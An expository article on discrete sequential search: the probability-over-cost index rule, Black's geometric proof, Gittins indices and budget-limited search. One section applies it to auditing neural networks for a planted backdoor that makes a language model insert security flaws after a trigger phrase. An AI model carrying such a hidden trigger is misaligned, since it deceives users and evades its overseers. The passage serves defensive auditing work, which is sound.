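# Discrete sequential search and the probability-over-cost index rule, with its use in auditing neural networks

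## The search problem and its terms

Discrete sequential search is a problem in probability theory and operations research. Someone is looking for a single object that is in one of several places, and must choose the order in which to look. They can look in only one place at a time, each look has a cost, and a look can miss the object even when it is there. A technician tracing a faulty part in a machine faces this problem, as does a researcher searching the inside of a neural network for signs of a behaviour that someone may have trained into it.

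Black (1965), in *Discrete Sequential Search*, set out the standard version in a few lines. A single *target* sits in one of several *cells* and cannot move. The searcher makes a sequence of separate *looks*, each in one cell, and stops when a look finds the target. Three numbers describe each cell:

- the *prior probability* $p$, the probability before any look that the target is in that cell;
- the *detection probability* $q$, the probability that one look in the cell finds the target if it is there (its complement, $r = 1 - q$, is the *overlook probability*);
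- the *cost* $c$ of one look there, in money, time or computation.

Notation varies between authors. Ross (1968), in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, uses alpha for the detection probability, while Kadane (1967), in *The Role of the Neyman-Pearson Lemma In the Theory of Discrete Search*, uses it for the overlook probability. The aim in the standard version is to minimise the expected cost, which is the average total cost of finding the target if the same search were repeated many times.

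This description assumes that the searcher knows $p$, $q$ and $c$ for every cell, and that the priors add up to one, so the target is certainly in one of the cells. Pollock (1964), in *Sequential Search and Detection*, relaxes the second assumption by adding a cell for "nowhere in the field". For readers who doubt that a prior exists when nobody placed the target at random, he suggests reading "plausibility" wherever the text has "probability", since the mathematics stays the same.

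The looks are also independent of one another, given where the target is. If $q$ is 0.3, a look in the right cell misses with probability 0.7, and three looks there all miss with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. Independence is a reasonable assumption when each miss has a separate, chance cause, such as a moment's inattention. It fails when the misses share a cause, such as a torch that is too weak to reach the back of a cupboard on any look.

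The model also assumes no false alarms, so a look in an empty cell never produces something that resembles the target. Pollock points out that most work on distributing search effort relies on this assumption, and that it removes half of the searcher's problem. Any positive signal must be the target, so the searcher only has to decide what to do until one arrives.

Finally, the standard problem takes the priors as given and assumes that the target does not react to the search. Norris (1962), in *Studies in Search for a Conscious Evader*, studied a target that does react, such as a moonshiner who watches where the federal agent searches each day and can move his still at night. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, reviews the case in which an opponent picks the hiding place to make the search as long as possible. Both cases are games between two players and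 need different mathematics.

### What a failed look changes

A look can fail because the target is somewhere else, or because the target is in the cell and the look missed it. In a 1963 guide for managers, summarised in Enslow's *A Bibliography of Search Theory and Reconnaissance Theory Literature* (1966), Russell Ackoff and Patrick Rivett call the first mistake "sampling error" and the second "observational error". The searcher cannot know which has happened but can calculate the probability of each with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

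Lidbetter gives the simplest example. The target is equally likely to be in either of two cells ($p$ = 1/2 each), and a look in the right cell finds it half the time ($q$ = 1/2 in both). Imagine 400 searches that each start with a look in cell 1. In 200 of them the target is in cell 1, and the look finds it in 100. That leaves 300 searches in which the look failed, 100 with the target in cell 1 and 200 with it in cell 2, so the probabilities after one failure are 1/3 for cell 1 and 2/3 for cell 2. If the searcher then looks in cell 2, that look finds the target in 100 of the 200 cases there. The remaining 200 searches are split evenly between the cells, so after this second failure the probabilities return to 1/2 each.

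Ross gives the general formula. If the current probability of cell $i$ is $p_i$ and a look there fails, then

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i(1-q_i)}{1-p_i q_i}, \qquad p_j' = \frac{p_j}{1-p_i q_i} \text{ for every other cell } j.$$

The denominator is the probability that the look fails. The searched cell loses probability and all the others gain, in proportion to what they had before, so a failure in cell 1 does not alter how cells 2 and 3 compare with each other. Applying the formula repeatedly gives the probabilities after any number of failures. If the searcher has looked $m_j$ times in each cell $j$ without success, the current probability of cell $i$ is

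$$\frac{p_i r_i^{m_i}}{\sum_j p_j r_j^{m_j}}.$$

This expression depends only on the number of failed looks in each cell, not on their order. Unless detection is perfect ($q$ = 1), no number of failures reduces a cell's probability to zero.

Not all of the early work included this updating. Norris describes a 1959 paper by Brian Gluss, on finding a faulty component in a complex system, in which a look either locates the fault or yields no information. A failed look therefore leaves the cell's probability unchanged, which contradicts Bayes' rule when looks are imperfect and independent. In the two-cell example, cell 1 would still have a probability of one half after a hundred failed looks there.

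The order of the looks affects the expected cost, though not what the searcher believes after a given set of failures. If every look in the two-cell example costs 1, a searcher who alternates between the cells spends 3.5 on average, while one who looks twice in cell 1, then twice in cell 2, and so on, spends about 3.67. A searcher who only ever looks in cell 1 has an infinite expected cost, because half the time the target is in cell 2 and the search never ends. Black generalises this last case to the rule that an optimal plan must allow infinitely many looks in every cell.

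### Where the problem came from

Enslow traces search theory to American operations research groups in the Second World War, which wanted better tactics against submarines, and calls Bernard Koopman's 1946 report *Search and Screening* the classic original work. According to Norris, the theory that came out of the war treated the search area as homogeneous. Later work divided the area into boxes and the search effort into separate looks.

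It is slightly unclear who first solved the discrete problem. Hall (1976), in *Sequential Search with Random Overlook Probabilities*, lists Richard Bellman, David Blackwell, William Black and Joseph Kadane as having independently found search rules that rank cells by the current chance of success per unit of cost. Lidbetter credits Bellman only with the case of perfect detection, where the searcher never needs to look in a cell twice, and traces it to an exercise in the 1957 book *Dynamic Programming* (chapter III, exercise 3). Kadane's 1967 report cites both Blackwell and Black, though it reaches its results by a different method.

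Stephen Pollock's report of May 1960, written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the first in this group of works to treat imperfect looks. Pollock used dynamic programming to find the best strategies for two cells. This technique solves a many-step decision by working out the best continuation from each state the searcher might reach. Staroverov (1963), in *A Problem on Searching*, allowed any number of cells but gave them all the same detection probability and the same cost, one unit of time per look. The journal received that paper in November 1961, before Black finished his master's thesis at MIT in June 1962. The thesis already contained a method for minimising the expected cost over several regions. Enslow, in an entry for Kenneth Scott's MIT thesis of January 1963, credits the policy to Black and Pollock.

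Blackwell's solution is the hardest to assign a date because it was in unpublished notes. Kadane, Ross and Lidbetter all cite it through David Matula's 1964 paper *A Periodic Optimal Search*, which is mainly about when the best sequence of looks eventually repeats itself. Lidbetter puts Blackwell first and treats Black's 1965 solution as independent, which is probably the fairest summary for the general problem, with unequal costs and imperfect detection. Black knew of Pollock's and Matula's work and regarded the problem as already well studied by dynamic programming. His contribution was mainly to simplify the solution by using a short geometric argument instead.

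### Layers, probes and audits

In a model audit, a person or team examines a trained neural network for behaviour that ordinary use does not reveal. A language model might, for instance, write sound code until a certain phrase appears in its input and then begin to insert security flaws. An auditor can test for this by trying many inputs and reading the outputs, but there are so many possible inputs that the auditor may never try that phrase. Auditors therefore also look inside the model. A neural network processes its input in a series of stages called *layers*. Each layer receives lists of numbers and passes on new ones, and the numbers that a given input produces at a given point are the *activations* at that point. Large language models have dozens of layers, and each layer contains smaller parts, or *components*, such as attention heads, which move information from one position in the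 text to another, and neurons, which each output one number.

People can't interpret raw activations directly, so auditors use tools. A *probe* is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum with a threshold, that the auditor trains to predict some property from a layer's activations, such as whether the model is processing a false statement. If the probe works on fresh examples, the layer contains information about the property in an easily readable form, although the model may not use it. Training a probe requires labelled examples, so the auditor must already suspect what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder*, which needs no labels, is a second network that the auditor trains to express each set of activations as a combination of a few *features* from a very large collection, and to rebuild the original activations from those few. A person can often make a fair guess at what a feature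 represents by reading the inputs that activate it most strongly, and so can search the collection for features related to a hidden behaviour.

Both tools normally examine one place in the network at a time. A probe trained for layer 12 has to be trained again for layer 30, and a sparse autoencoder takes far more computation to train than a probe, plus hours of staff time to read through its features. An auditor with limited computing time and staff therefore has to decide where to look next after each unsuccessful attempt. In search terms, the layers or components are the cells, the trace of the behaviour is the target, and one application of a tool is a look. A tool can miss a trace that is there, so $q$ is below one. Auditors can estimate $q$ on test models with a *planted behaviour*, one deliberately trained into the model. The search model fits auditing imperfectly, because a behaviour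 may leave traces in several layers at once, and running the same probe again on the same data gives the same answer, so the second look adds no information.

### A three-cell example

A small example with invented numbers brings out the difficulty of choosing. Three cells differ in all three respects:

| Cell | Prior probability $p$ | Detection probability $q$ | Overlook probability $r$ | Cost $c$ |
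|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

The target is most likely to be in A, but a look there often misses it even when it is present. The chance that the first look succeeds, $p$ × $q$, is 0.15 in A, 0.18 in B and 0.16 in C. A searcher who goes to the most likely place starts with A, one who wants the best chance of immediate success starts with B, and one who wants the look with the lowest cost starts with C.

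Failed looks also differ in how much they change the probabilities. A failed look in C costs 1 and lowers that cell's probability from 0.20 to about 0.05, nearly ruling it out. A failed look in A costs 3 and lowers its probability only from 0.50 to about 0.41, so A remains the most likely of the three cells. The problem is to choose the first look that minimizes the expected cost of the whole search.

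## The index rule and why it minimises expected cost

In the three-cell example the best first look is in C, the cell least likely to contain the target. The rule behind this answer is to look next wherever the current probability of finding the target, divided by the cost of the look, is highest. If $p_i'$ is the current probability of cell $i$, the searcher compares the cells by

$$\frac{p_i' q_i}{c_i}.$$

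Black compares this to shopping where one expects to get the most for each dollar. The rule considers only the next look and ignores what the searcher would learn about the other cells if that look failed. Yet no plan has a lower expected cost, even one that takes all later looks into account.

### Two forms of the rule

The searcher can also rank the cells without updating any probabilities. For a cell already searched $m_i$ times without success, the *index* is

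$$\frac{p_i q_i r_i^{m_i}}{c_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the original prior. The numerator is the probability, as judged before the search begins, that the target is in cell $i$, that the first $m_i$ looks there miss it and that the next look finds it.

Both forms always rank the cells in the same order. Recall that the current probability of a cell is $p_i r_i^{m_i}/S$, where $S$, the sum of $p_j r_j^{m_j}$ over all the cells, is the probability that every look so far fails. Hence

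$$\frac{p_i' q_i}{c_i} = \frac{1}{S} \cdot \frac{p_i q_i r_i^{m_i}}{c_i}.$$

Since $S$ is the same for every cell, dividing by it cannot change which cell comes out highest.

For example, suppose one look in each of the three cells has failed, which has probability $S$ = 0.51. The indices are now 0.035 for A, 0.036 for B and 0.032 for C. Dividing each by $S$ gives the current chance of success per unit of cost, which is about 0.069 for A, 0.071 for B and 0.063 for C. B is narrowly ahead both before and after the division.

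The index is easier to calculate with, because a failed look changes the current probability of every cell but the index of only the cell just searched. The first form, which uses current probabilities, is more useful to someone who wants to know what the next look is worth now, for instance when deciding whether to give up.

The rule is simpler in some special cases. If every cell has the same detection probability and the same cost, the searcher looks in the most probable cell. If detection is perfect, each cell needs only one look, and the searcher takes the cells in decreasing order of $p/c$. Lidbetter notes that this last case is equivalent to Smith's rule in scheduling, which orders jobs on one machine by importance per hour of work, highest first.

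### The three cells, look by look

Each further look in a cell multiplies its index by that cell's overlook probability, so the indices are quick to write out:

| Cell | 1st look | 2nd look | 3rd look | 4th look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.050 | 0.035 | 0.0245 | 0.0172 |
| B | 0.090 | 0.036 | 0.0144 | 0.0058 |
| C | 0.160 | 0.032 | 0.0064 | 0.0013 |

To get the plan, the searcher picks out the entries from largest to smallest. The order begins C, B, A, B, A, C:

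| Look | Cell | Index | Total cost so far | Probability of having found the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 0.160 | 1 | 0.160 |
| 2 | B | 0.090 | 3 | 0.340 |
| 3 | A | 0.050 | 6 | 0.490 |
| 4 | B | 0.036 | 8 | 0.562 |
| 5 | A | 0.035 | 11 | 0.667 |
| 6 | C | 0.032 | 12 | 0.699 |

The next two looks are both in A. Cell A has the lowest detection probability of the three, so failed looks there reduce its index slowly, and it repeatedly has the highest index.

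A searcher who always looks in the most probable cell does much worse at first. A is still the most probable cell after one failed look, so this searcher looks there twice. These two looks cost 6 units and find the target with probability 0.255, against 0.49 under the index rule. The next three looks, in B, A and C, raise the probability to 0.6685 at a total cost of 12, against 0.699 under the index rule. The gap is now small because the two searchers have made nearly the same looks. The index searcher has made one more look in each of B and C, and one fewer in A.

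However, the expected cost depends on the whole search, including the early part where the gap is wide. It is about 11.1 under the index rule, about 13.9 for the searcher who always looks in the most probable cell, and about 11.5 for one who ignores cost and always takes the look most likely to succeed. In this example, most of the benefit comes from taking detection probability into account. Dividing by cost adds a smaller improvement, which would be larger if the costs were more unequal. A searcher who always takes the lowest-cost look never leaves C and has an infinite expected cost.

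### Black's proof

Black proves the rule with a picture. The argument has four steps, and each relies on different assumptions of the standard problem.

**Expected cost is an area.** The searcher pays for a look only if all the earlier ones failed. The expected cost of a plan is therefore the sum, over all its looks, of the cost of the look times the probability that the search gets that far. If $c_{(k)}$ is the cost of the $k$th look and $P_k$ is the probability that one of the first $k$ looks finds the target,

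$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} c_{(k)}\,(1 - P_{k-1}).$$

For the order C, B, A, the first three terms are 1 × 1, 2 × 0.84 and 3 × 0.66, which add up to 4.66.

We can plot $P$ against total cost, marking a point after each look and joining the points with straight lines. Each term of the sum is then the area of a vertical strip. The strip's width is the cost of the look, and it runs from height $P_{k-1}$, reached before the look, up to height 1. The expected cost is the total area of the strips. This step assumes that the search stops at the first success, which relies on there being no false alarms, and that the searcher cares only about average cost.

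Black warns against an equally natural-looking formula, which multiplies the total cost at each look by the probability of finding the target on exactly that look, then adds the results. This formula leaves out searches that never end. For a searcher who never leaves C, it gives an expected cost of 0.25 because it counts only the 20% of cases in which the target is in C. The true expected cost is infinite.

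**Every sensible plan contains the same triangles.** The line on the graph rises during each look and cuts the strip into a triangle below and a four-sided piece above. The triangle's base is the cost of the look, $c_i$. Its height is the probability that this look is the one that finds the target, which is $p_i q_i r_i^m$ for the look after $m$ failures in cell $i$. Neither depends on when the look happens or on what the searcher did in other cells.

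A plan with a finite expected cost returns to every cell infinitely often. Any two such plans therefore include the same looks (the first look in A, the second look in A, and so on for every cell), so their graphs contain the same triangles in a different order. The total area of the triangles is always half the sum of $p_i c_i$, which is 1.15 in the example. The only area a plan can reduce is the area above the line.

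The triangle argument relies on most of the assumptions of the standard problem. The height is $p_i q_i r_i^m$ only if the looks in a cell are independent, the target stays where it is, and there is only one target. If there were traces in both A and B, a look in A would be less likely to make the first discovery if it came after several looks in B, so the height of its triangle would depend on the order of the looks. The base is fixed only if a look costs the same whenever it happens, which rules out an extra cost for moving from one cell to another.

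The slope of a triangle is its height divided by its base, which is the index. Suppose the triangles could be arranged in any order. At any given total cost, the line's height is the sum of each slope used so far multiplied by the cost it covers, and this sum is largest when the steepest triangles come first. The line for the steepest-first order is therefore never below the line for any other order, so the area above it is as small as possible.

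The line is at least as high at every point, although being higher on average would be enough to minimise the expected cost. This stronger result also matters to a searcher with a fixed budget. The proof requires a steepest triangle to start with, which might not exist when there are infinitely many triangles. One exists here because the slopes in each cell shrink geometrically, so only finitely many are above any given positive level.

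**A searcher can follow the steepest-first order.** The looks in each cell must be made in sequence, so some arrangements of the triangles are not possible searches. Within a cell, each triangle is less steep than the one before it by the factor $r_i$, so sorting all the triangles by slope keeps that cell's looks in sequence. This step requires only that the ratio of detection probability to cost falls from one look in a cell to the next. If the ratio rose, for example because a second look cost much less than the first, the sorted order could place the second look before the first and be impossible to follow.

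The proof also shows why the searcher can safely ignore what they would learn from a failed look. Delaying a look doesn't change the height or base of its triangle, so the searcher only has to decide which triangle to use up first.

Conversely, every plan with the lowest possible expected cost follows the index rule throughout. Clarkson, Lin and Glazebrook (2021), in *A Classical Search Game in Discrete Locations*, credit this result to a 1983 proof by Sheldon Ross. Two optimal plans can therefore differ only in how they break ties.

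### Exchanging two neighbouring looks

A second proof compares two plans that differ only in the order of two neighbouring looks. Suppose the search has failed so far, which had probability $S$, and the searcher is about to look once in cell $i$ and once in cell $j$. Let $a$ be the probability, judged from the start, that the look in $i$ finds the target, and $b$ the same for the look in $j$. The expected cost of the two looks is

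$$c_i S + c_j (S - a) \quad \text{with } i \text{ first}, \qquad c_j S + c_i (S - b) \quad \text{with } j \text{ first}.$$

The first expression minus the second is $c_i b - c_j a$. Looking in $i$ first has the lower expected cost exactly when $a/c_i$ is greater than $b/c_j$, that is, when $i$ has the higher index.

The comparison is valid only if $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the same in both orders, which again excludes switching costs. The order must also not affect the rest of the search, and it doesn't, because both orders produce the same number of failures in each cell and the current probabilities depend only on those numbers.

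Repeated swaps extend this result from one pair to a whole plan. Take any plan with a finite expected cost. The look with the highest index appears somewhere in it. Because indices fall within each cell, this is the first look in its cell, so the searcher can move it to the front one place at a time without passing another look in the same cell. Every look it passes has an equal or lower index, so no swap raises the expected cost. The searcher then moves the look with the second-highest index to second place in the same way, and so on. After $n$ rounds, the plan opens with the first $n$ looks of the index order, and its expected cost is no higher than the original plan's. Since this is true for every $n$, the expected cost of the complete index order is also no higher than the original plan's.

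Norris used a version of this argument in 1962 for two boxes with looks of equal length. He asked at what prior a searcher would be indifferent between looking in box 1 then box 2 and looking in box 2 then box 1. Both expressions for expected search time end in the same term for the search after these two looks. That term cancels, leaving the condition $p_1 q_1 = p_2 q_2$. The argument in his main text assumes that a single dividing point exists, and he gives the rigorous proof in an appendix.

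Unlike the picture, the exchange argument gives the amount that a mistake adds to the expected cost. In the example, the fourth and fifth looks are in B and A, with indices of 0.036 and 0.035. Reversing them raises the expected cost by 3 × 0.072 − 2 × 0.105, or 0.006, which is negligible in a search that costs 11.1 on average. Starting with A and then C, instead of C and then A, adds 3 × 0.16 − 1 × 0.15, or 0.33. Errors in the estimates of $p$, $q$ and $c$ therefore do little harm if they only reverse two cells with nearly equal indices.

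### A plan written down in advance

The searcher can work out the entire sequence of looks before starting, rather than reapplying the rule after each failure. Norris explains that the search ends with the first success, so whenever there is still a decision to make, every look so far has failed. The target cannot react, and no look gives a partial clue. Each stage therefore has only one possible history, and the searcher needs to prepare only one decision for it. Someone else can then carry out the sequence without knowing the probabilities.

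A fixed list would no longer be enough if looks could return hints. A technician who hears a faint rattle while testing one part learns more than whether the test succeeded, so the plan has to branch on what each look reveals. A fixed list would also be a weakness against an opponent who chose the hiding place knowing how the searcher thinks. Clarkson and colleagues show that the searcher can then play optimally by choosing at random among at most as many such lists as there are cells.

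When two cells tie for the highest index, the searcher can look in either. In the two-cell example with equal priors and detection probabilities of one half, the cells tie before the first look and whenever both have been searched equally often without success. Lidbetter points out that a sequence is optimal there exactly when looks 1 and 2 are in different cells, looks 3 and 4 are in different cells, and so on. The searcher could therefore choose the order within each pair at random without raising the expected cost.

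### Evenly spaced points, and when the sequence repeats

Black offers another way to see the whole sequence at once. Taking the logarithm of the index gives

$$\log\frac{p_i q_i}{c_i} + m_i \log r_i,$$

which falls by the same amount, $|\log r_i|$, with every look in the cell. If the searcher marks these values on a line, the points for each cell are evenly spaced, and the plan is to read off the points from right to left. With natural logarithms, the points in the example begin as follows:

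| Cell | Points, from the right | Spacing |
|---|---|---|
| A | −3.00, −3.35, −3.71, −4.07 | 0.36 |
| B | −2.41, −3.32, −4.24, −5.16 | 0.92 |
| C | −1.83, −3.44, −5.05, −6.66 | 1.61 |

The prior and the cost of a cell affect only where its row of points starts, while the spacing depends only on the overlook probability. In a long search, cells with more closely spaced points get more looks, so each cell's share of the looks depends only on the overlook probabilities. The shares here tend towards 62% for A, 24% for B and 14% for C, whatever the priors and costs, as long as none of them is zero.

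The picture also shows that errors in the prior and in the detection probability affect the plan differently. If the searcher overestimates the prior odds of A by a factor of two, every point for A is 0.69 too far to the right. That is about two of A's steps, so the searcher stays about two looks ahead in A compared with the correct plan. An error in the detection probability changes the spacing between points, so the plan drifts further from the correct one as the search goes on.

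Matula's 1964 paper gave necessary and sufficient conditions for the sequence to settle into a repeating pattern. For two cells, Norris shows that the current probabilities return to an earlier value after $n_1$ looks in the first cell and $n_2$ in the second if

$$r_1^{n_1} = r_2^{n_2}.$$

Both cells' weights have then fallen by the same factor, so the cells compare exactly as they did before. Such whole numbers exist when the ratio of the logarithms of the overlook probabilities is rational. In the picture, this means that some whole number of steps in one row covers the same distance as some whole number of steps in the other. For any number of cells, the condition is that there are whole numbers $k_i$ that make $r_i^{k_i}$ the same for every cell (Bui, Lidbetter and Lin, 2023, *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game*). Each cycle then contains $k_i$ looks in cell $i$.

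In one of Lidbetter's examples, the detection probabilities are 1/2 and 15/16. Four failed looks in the first cell reduce its weight to 1/16 of what it was, and one failed look in the second cell reduces that cell's weight by the same factor, so the sequence repeats every five looks.

The search sequence may not start repeating immediately. Suppose two cells have equal costs and detection probabilities of one half, but cell 1 has a prior of 0.9. The searcher looks in cell 1 four times before looking in cell 2, and alternates from then on. Under the index rule, the probabilities eventually enter a range that they never leave, which Norris calls the recurrent region. Whether the sequence repeats also depends on how ties are broken. If the cells are tied before each pair of looks and the searcher tosses a coin to choose the order, the plan is optimal but will almost certainly never repeat. Bui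 and colleagues get repeating sequences by always breaking ties in the same order of preference.

The sequence of looks in the three-cell example never repeats exactly. Any power of 0.7, written as a fraction, has a power of 7 in its numerator, and no power of 0.4 or 0.2 does, so the weights of A and B can never fall by exactly the same factor. They can come close, since 18 failed looks reduce A's weight to 0.00163 of its starting value and 7 reduce B's to 0.00164. Such near-matches always exist, though they may require very long cycles. This matters little in practice, because a few multiplications give the next look whether or not the sequence repeats. Periodicity matters more in theory, because it allows the expected cost to be written as an exact formula instead of only as an infinite sum.

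### The rule as a Gittins index

In the 1970s, statisticians found a much more general rule of the same type for the *multi-armed bandit* problem, which is named after slot machines. A player faces several machines, or arms, and can play only one at a time. In Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, each arm is in a state that the player can see. Playing an arm gives a reward that depends on its state, then moves the arm to a new state according to known probabilities. The other arms stay in the same state and give no reward. A reward $t$ steps in the future is multiplied by $\beta^t$, where the discount factor $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, and the player wants to maximise the expected total of these discounted rewards.

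The problem looks as though it should require planning across all the arms together. John Gittins proved that it does not. The player can calculate a single number for each arm, without reference to the others, and always play the arm with the highest. This number, the *Gittins index*, is

$$G = \sup_{\tau \ge 1} \frac{E\left[\text{discounted reward from the arm up to time } \tau\right]}{E\left[\text{discounted time up to } \tau\right]},$$

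where $\tau$ is a rule for when to stop playing the arm, using only what the player has seen so far. In words, it is the best average rate of reward that the arm can offer under the best choice of when to leave it.

The option of leaving an arm matters when the player learns about the arm by playing it. Weber gives the example of two drugs whose success rates are unknown, with $\beta$ = 0.9. One has had 2 successes and 3 failures, so its estimated success rate is 0.429. The other has had 6 successes and 7 failures, so its estimate is 0.467. The first still has a slightly higher index, 0.5163 against 0.5156, because less is known about it. It may turn out to be much better than its estimate, and if it doesn't, the doctor can switch.

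Frank Kelly pointed out, in a published comment on Gittins's 1979 paper, that Blackwell's search rule is a Gittins index policy, so Clarkson and colleagues call any sequence that follows the rule a "Gittins search sequence". Each cell is an arm, and its state is the number of failed looks there. The look after $m$ failures in cell $i$ takes time $c_i$ and yields a reward of $p_i q_i r_i^m$ when it ends. This index form matters because a cell's current probability changes when the searcher looks elsewhere (a failure in B makes A more likely), whereas $p_i q_i r_i^m$ changes only when the searcher looks in cell $i$.

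The total discounted reward is then the expected value of $\beta^T$, where $T$ is the time at which the search succeeds. When $\beta$ is close to 1, $\beta^T$ is close to $1 - (1-\beta)T$, and so maximising the reward amounts to minimising the expected time. Weber works out the index of a job that takes time $t$ and pays $R$ on completion, and putting a look in place of the job gives

$$(1-\beta)\,\frac{p_i q_i r_i^m\, \beta^{c_i}}{1-\beta^{c_i}},$$

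which approaches $p_i q_i r_i^m / c_i$ as $\beta$ approaches 1.

The complicated part of calculating a Gittins index is choosing when to leave an option, but this choice is unnecessary in search. A drug can become more attractive after a good result, but a successful look in a cell ends the search, and a failed one makes the next look there less valuable. A second or third look can therefore only lower the average chance of finding the target per unit of cost. The best rate always comes from a single look, so a rule based on one look at a time is enough.

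For the standard problem, the equivalence adds a new name and a second explanation. Black's four-page proof predates bandit theory and uses none of it, but it is closely related to Weber's. In Weber's proof, a gambler pays a charge for each play of an arm, and whoever sets the charge lowers it whenever the gambler would otherwise leave. The charges on each arm therefore never rise, and the best policy merges them into one list from highest to lowest, much as Black does with his triangles.

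The bandit formulation helps when the problem changes. If an early discovery is worth more than a late one, the formula with $\beta$ below 1 gives the correct ranking. With $\beta$ = 0.9 per unit of cost, the fifth and sixth looks in the three-cell example swap places, because discounting penalises the slow looks in A. If a cell's later looks have a higher ratio of probability to cost than its first, the Gittins index still applies, and the best stopping rule then covers several looks. A target that moves between looks would break the index rule, as would an added cost for switching cells, because the bandit model assumes that nothing happens in a cell while the searcher is elsewhere.

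## Fixed budgets and when to stop

The index rule minimises the expected cost of a search that continues until it finds the target. Many searches stop sooner. A rescue team may have fuel for only one flight, and a company looking for a fault may decide that finding it isn't worth another week of testing. A searcher with a fixed budget wants the highest probability of finding the target within that budget. If the searcher can give up at any time, the aim is to maximise the expected value of finding the target minus the expected cost of looking.

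These aims can lead to different first decisions. Suppose detection is perfect, cell 1 has a prior of 0.45 and costs 2, and cell 2 has a prior of 0.55 and costs 3. A searcher who will continue until the target is found should start in cell 1, which gives an expected cost of 3.65 instead of 3.9. A searcher with exactly 3 units to spend should look in cell 2, which finds the target with probability 0.55 instead of 0.45. A searcher who values the target at 3 shouldn't search either cell.

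### The best chance within a budget

When every look costs the same, the first two aims agree. A budget is then a number of looks, and Kadane credits Milton Chew's 1965 dissertation, which led to a 1967 paper, with proving that the index rule gives the highest probability of detection for any such number. The searcher doesn't need to know the number in advance, because the best ten looks are the best nine plus one more. The rule therefore also minimizes expected cost, because it makes every term in Black's sum for that cost as small as possible. It also minimizes the median search length.

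For a given budget, only the number of looks in each cell matters. Chakraborty, Kasthurirangan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Methods for Searching with an Imperfect Sensor*, show this for a robot searching a set of points. If the plan includes $m_i$ looks in cell $i$, the probability of finding the target is

$$\sum_i p_i\left(1 - r_i^{m_i}\right),$$

whatever the order. The budget problem is therefore to choose a set of looks, while the expected-cost problem is to choose a sequence. A searcher who can keep unspent money should still make the chosen looks in index order, because an early success saves more.

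The detection probability in this formula depends on the searcher's priors. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) distinguishes it from the true detection probability, which depends on where the target actually is. In the earlier three-cell example, a budget of 6 allows one look in each cell, for a detection probability of 0.49. If the target is in A, this plan finds it with probability 0.3, whereas two looks in A would find it with probability 0.51. The rule gives the best average detection probability under the searcher's priors, so it can do badly if those priors are wrong.

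### Kadane's threshold

Kadane extended Chew's result to unequal costs with the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests. Suppose a statistician wants to test whether a coin is fair or favours heads, and must choose in advance which results will lead them to reject fairness. Each result they include adds its probability under a fair coin to the risk of a false alarm, and its probability under a biased coin to the chance of a correct detection. If the risk of a false alarm can be at most 5%, the best test ranks the results by the second probability divided by the first and includes them from the top down until that risk reaches 5%.

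The probabilities of the results may not add up to exactly 5%. In five tosses of a fair coin, five heads has a probability of 3.1%, but adding four heads brings the total to 18.75%. The statistician can reach exactly 5% by always rejecting fairness after five heads and randomly rejecting it 12% of the time after four heads.

In a search, each possible look corresponds to a result of the test. Its cost replaces the false-alarm probability, its chance of finding the target replaces the chance of a correct detection, and the budget replaces the 5%. The costs of all possible looks add up to infinity, unlike probabilities, so Kadane first proved a version of the lemma that allows infinite totals. He then showed that for any budget $M$ there is a threshold $\lambda$ such that the best plan includes every look with

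$$\frac{p_i q_i r_i^{m}}{c_i} > \lambda,$$

excludes every look below the threshold, and includes enough of those exactly at it to spend $M$. As with the coin, one look may have to be divided. The searcher either makes part of it, paying a fraction of the cost for the same fraction of the chance, or makes the whole look with that probability. In the second case the search only stays within the budget on average.

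The proof is short. For each look, let $v$ be its chance of finding the target and $c$ its cost. Let $x$ be the fraction of the look that the threshold plan includes, and $y$ the fraction that some rival plan includes. Then

$$(x - y)(v - \lambda c) \ge 0$$

for every look, because $x$ is 1 when $v$ is greater than $\lambda c$ and 0 when it is smaller. Adding this up over all looks shows that the threshold plan's advantage in detection probability is at least $\lambda$ times the extra amount it spends. The threshold plan spends the whole budget and the rival can't spend more, so this amount is never negative.

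Kadane also used this argument to derive a result about expected cost, but he counted only half the cost of the successful look. On average, the omitted half equals the area of the triangles in Black's picture. That area is the same for every plan that eventually finds the target, so the plan that minimizes Kadane's expected cost is also best when the full cost is counted.

### When looks cannot be divided

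Often a searcher can't make part of a look and must never exceed the budget. Suppose the budget in the three-cell example is 10 units. The first four looks under the index rule cost 8 and find the target with probability 0.562. The fifth, in A, costs 3, but only 2 units remain. If the searcher could make two-thirds of this look, the probability would rise to 0.632. If they instead skip it and spend the 2 units on further looks in C, the probability rises to about 0.600. A better plan is two looks in A, one in B and two in C, which costs exactly 10 and finds the target with probability 0.627. This plan omits the second look in B, although that look has a higher index than the second look in A.

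The *knapsack problem* is to choose whole items that give the most value within a limit. Kadane recognised that choosing looks within a fixed budget is a problem of this kind. The best set of looks never includes the third look in a cell without the second, because all looks in a cell cost the same and the earlier ones have more value.

No known fast method solves every knapsack problem, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that the search problem is just as hard, even when detection is perfect. They turn each item into a location, with the item's value as its probability and the item's weight as its search cost. They place the locations so close together that travel between them takes less than half a unit of time. A fast method for the search problem would therefore solve any knapsack problem.

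This hardness matters only when the costs are large or finely graded. If they are modest whole numbers, dynamic programming finds the exact answer. Chakraborty and colleagues add the cells one at a time and record the best probability for each budget from zero to the limit. For each new cell, they try every number of looks that fits the budget and give the rest of the budget to the earlier cells. In the example, with A and B already added, the last step gives 0.507 with no looks in C, 0.595 with one, 0.627 with two and 0.600 with three. The work grows with the number of cells and the square of the budget.

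Kadane's result bounds the performance of the best whole-look plan without this calculation. That plan does at least as well as the index rule stopped at the last look that fits the budget, and no better than the threshold plan with a divided look. In the example, these bounds are 0.562 and 0.632. In the two-cell example at the start of this section, they are 0.45 and 0.633, and the best plan reaches 0.55.

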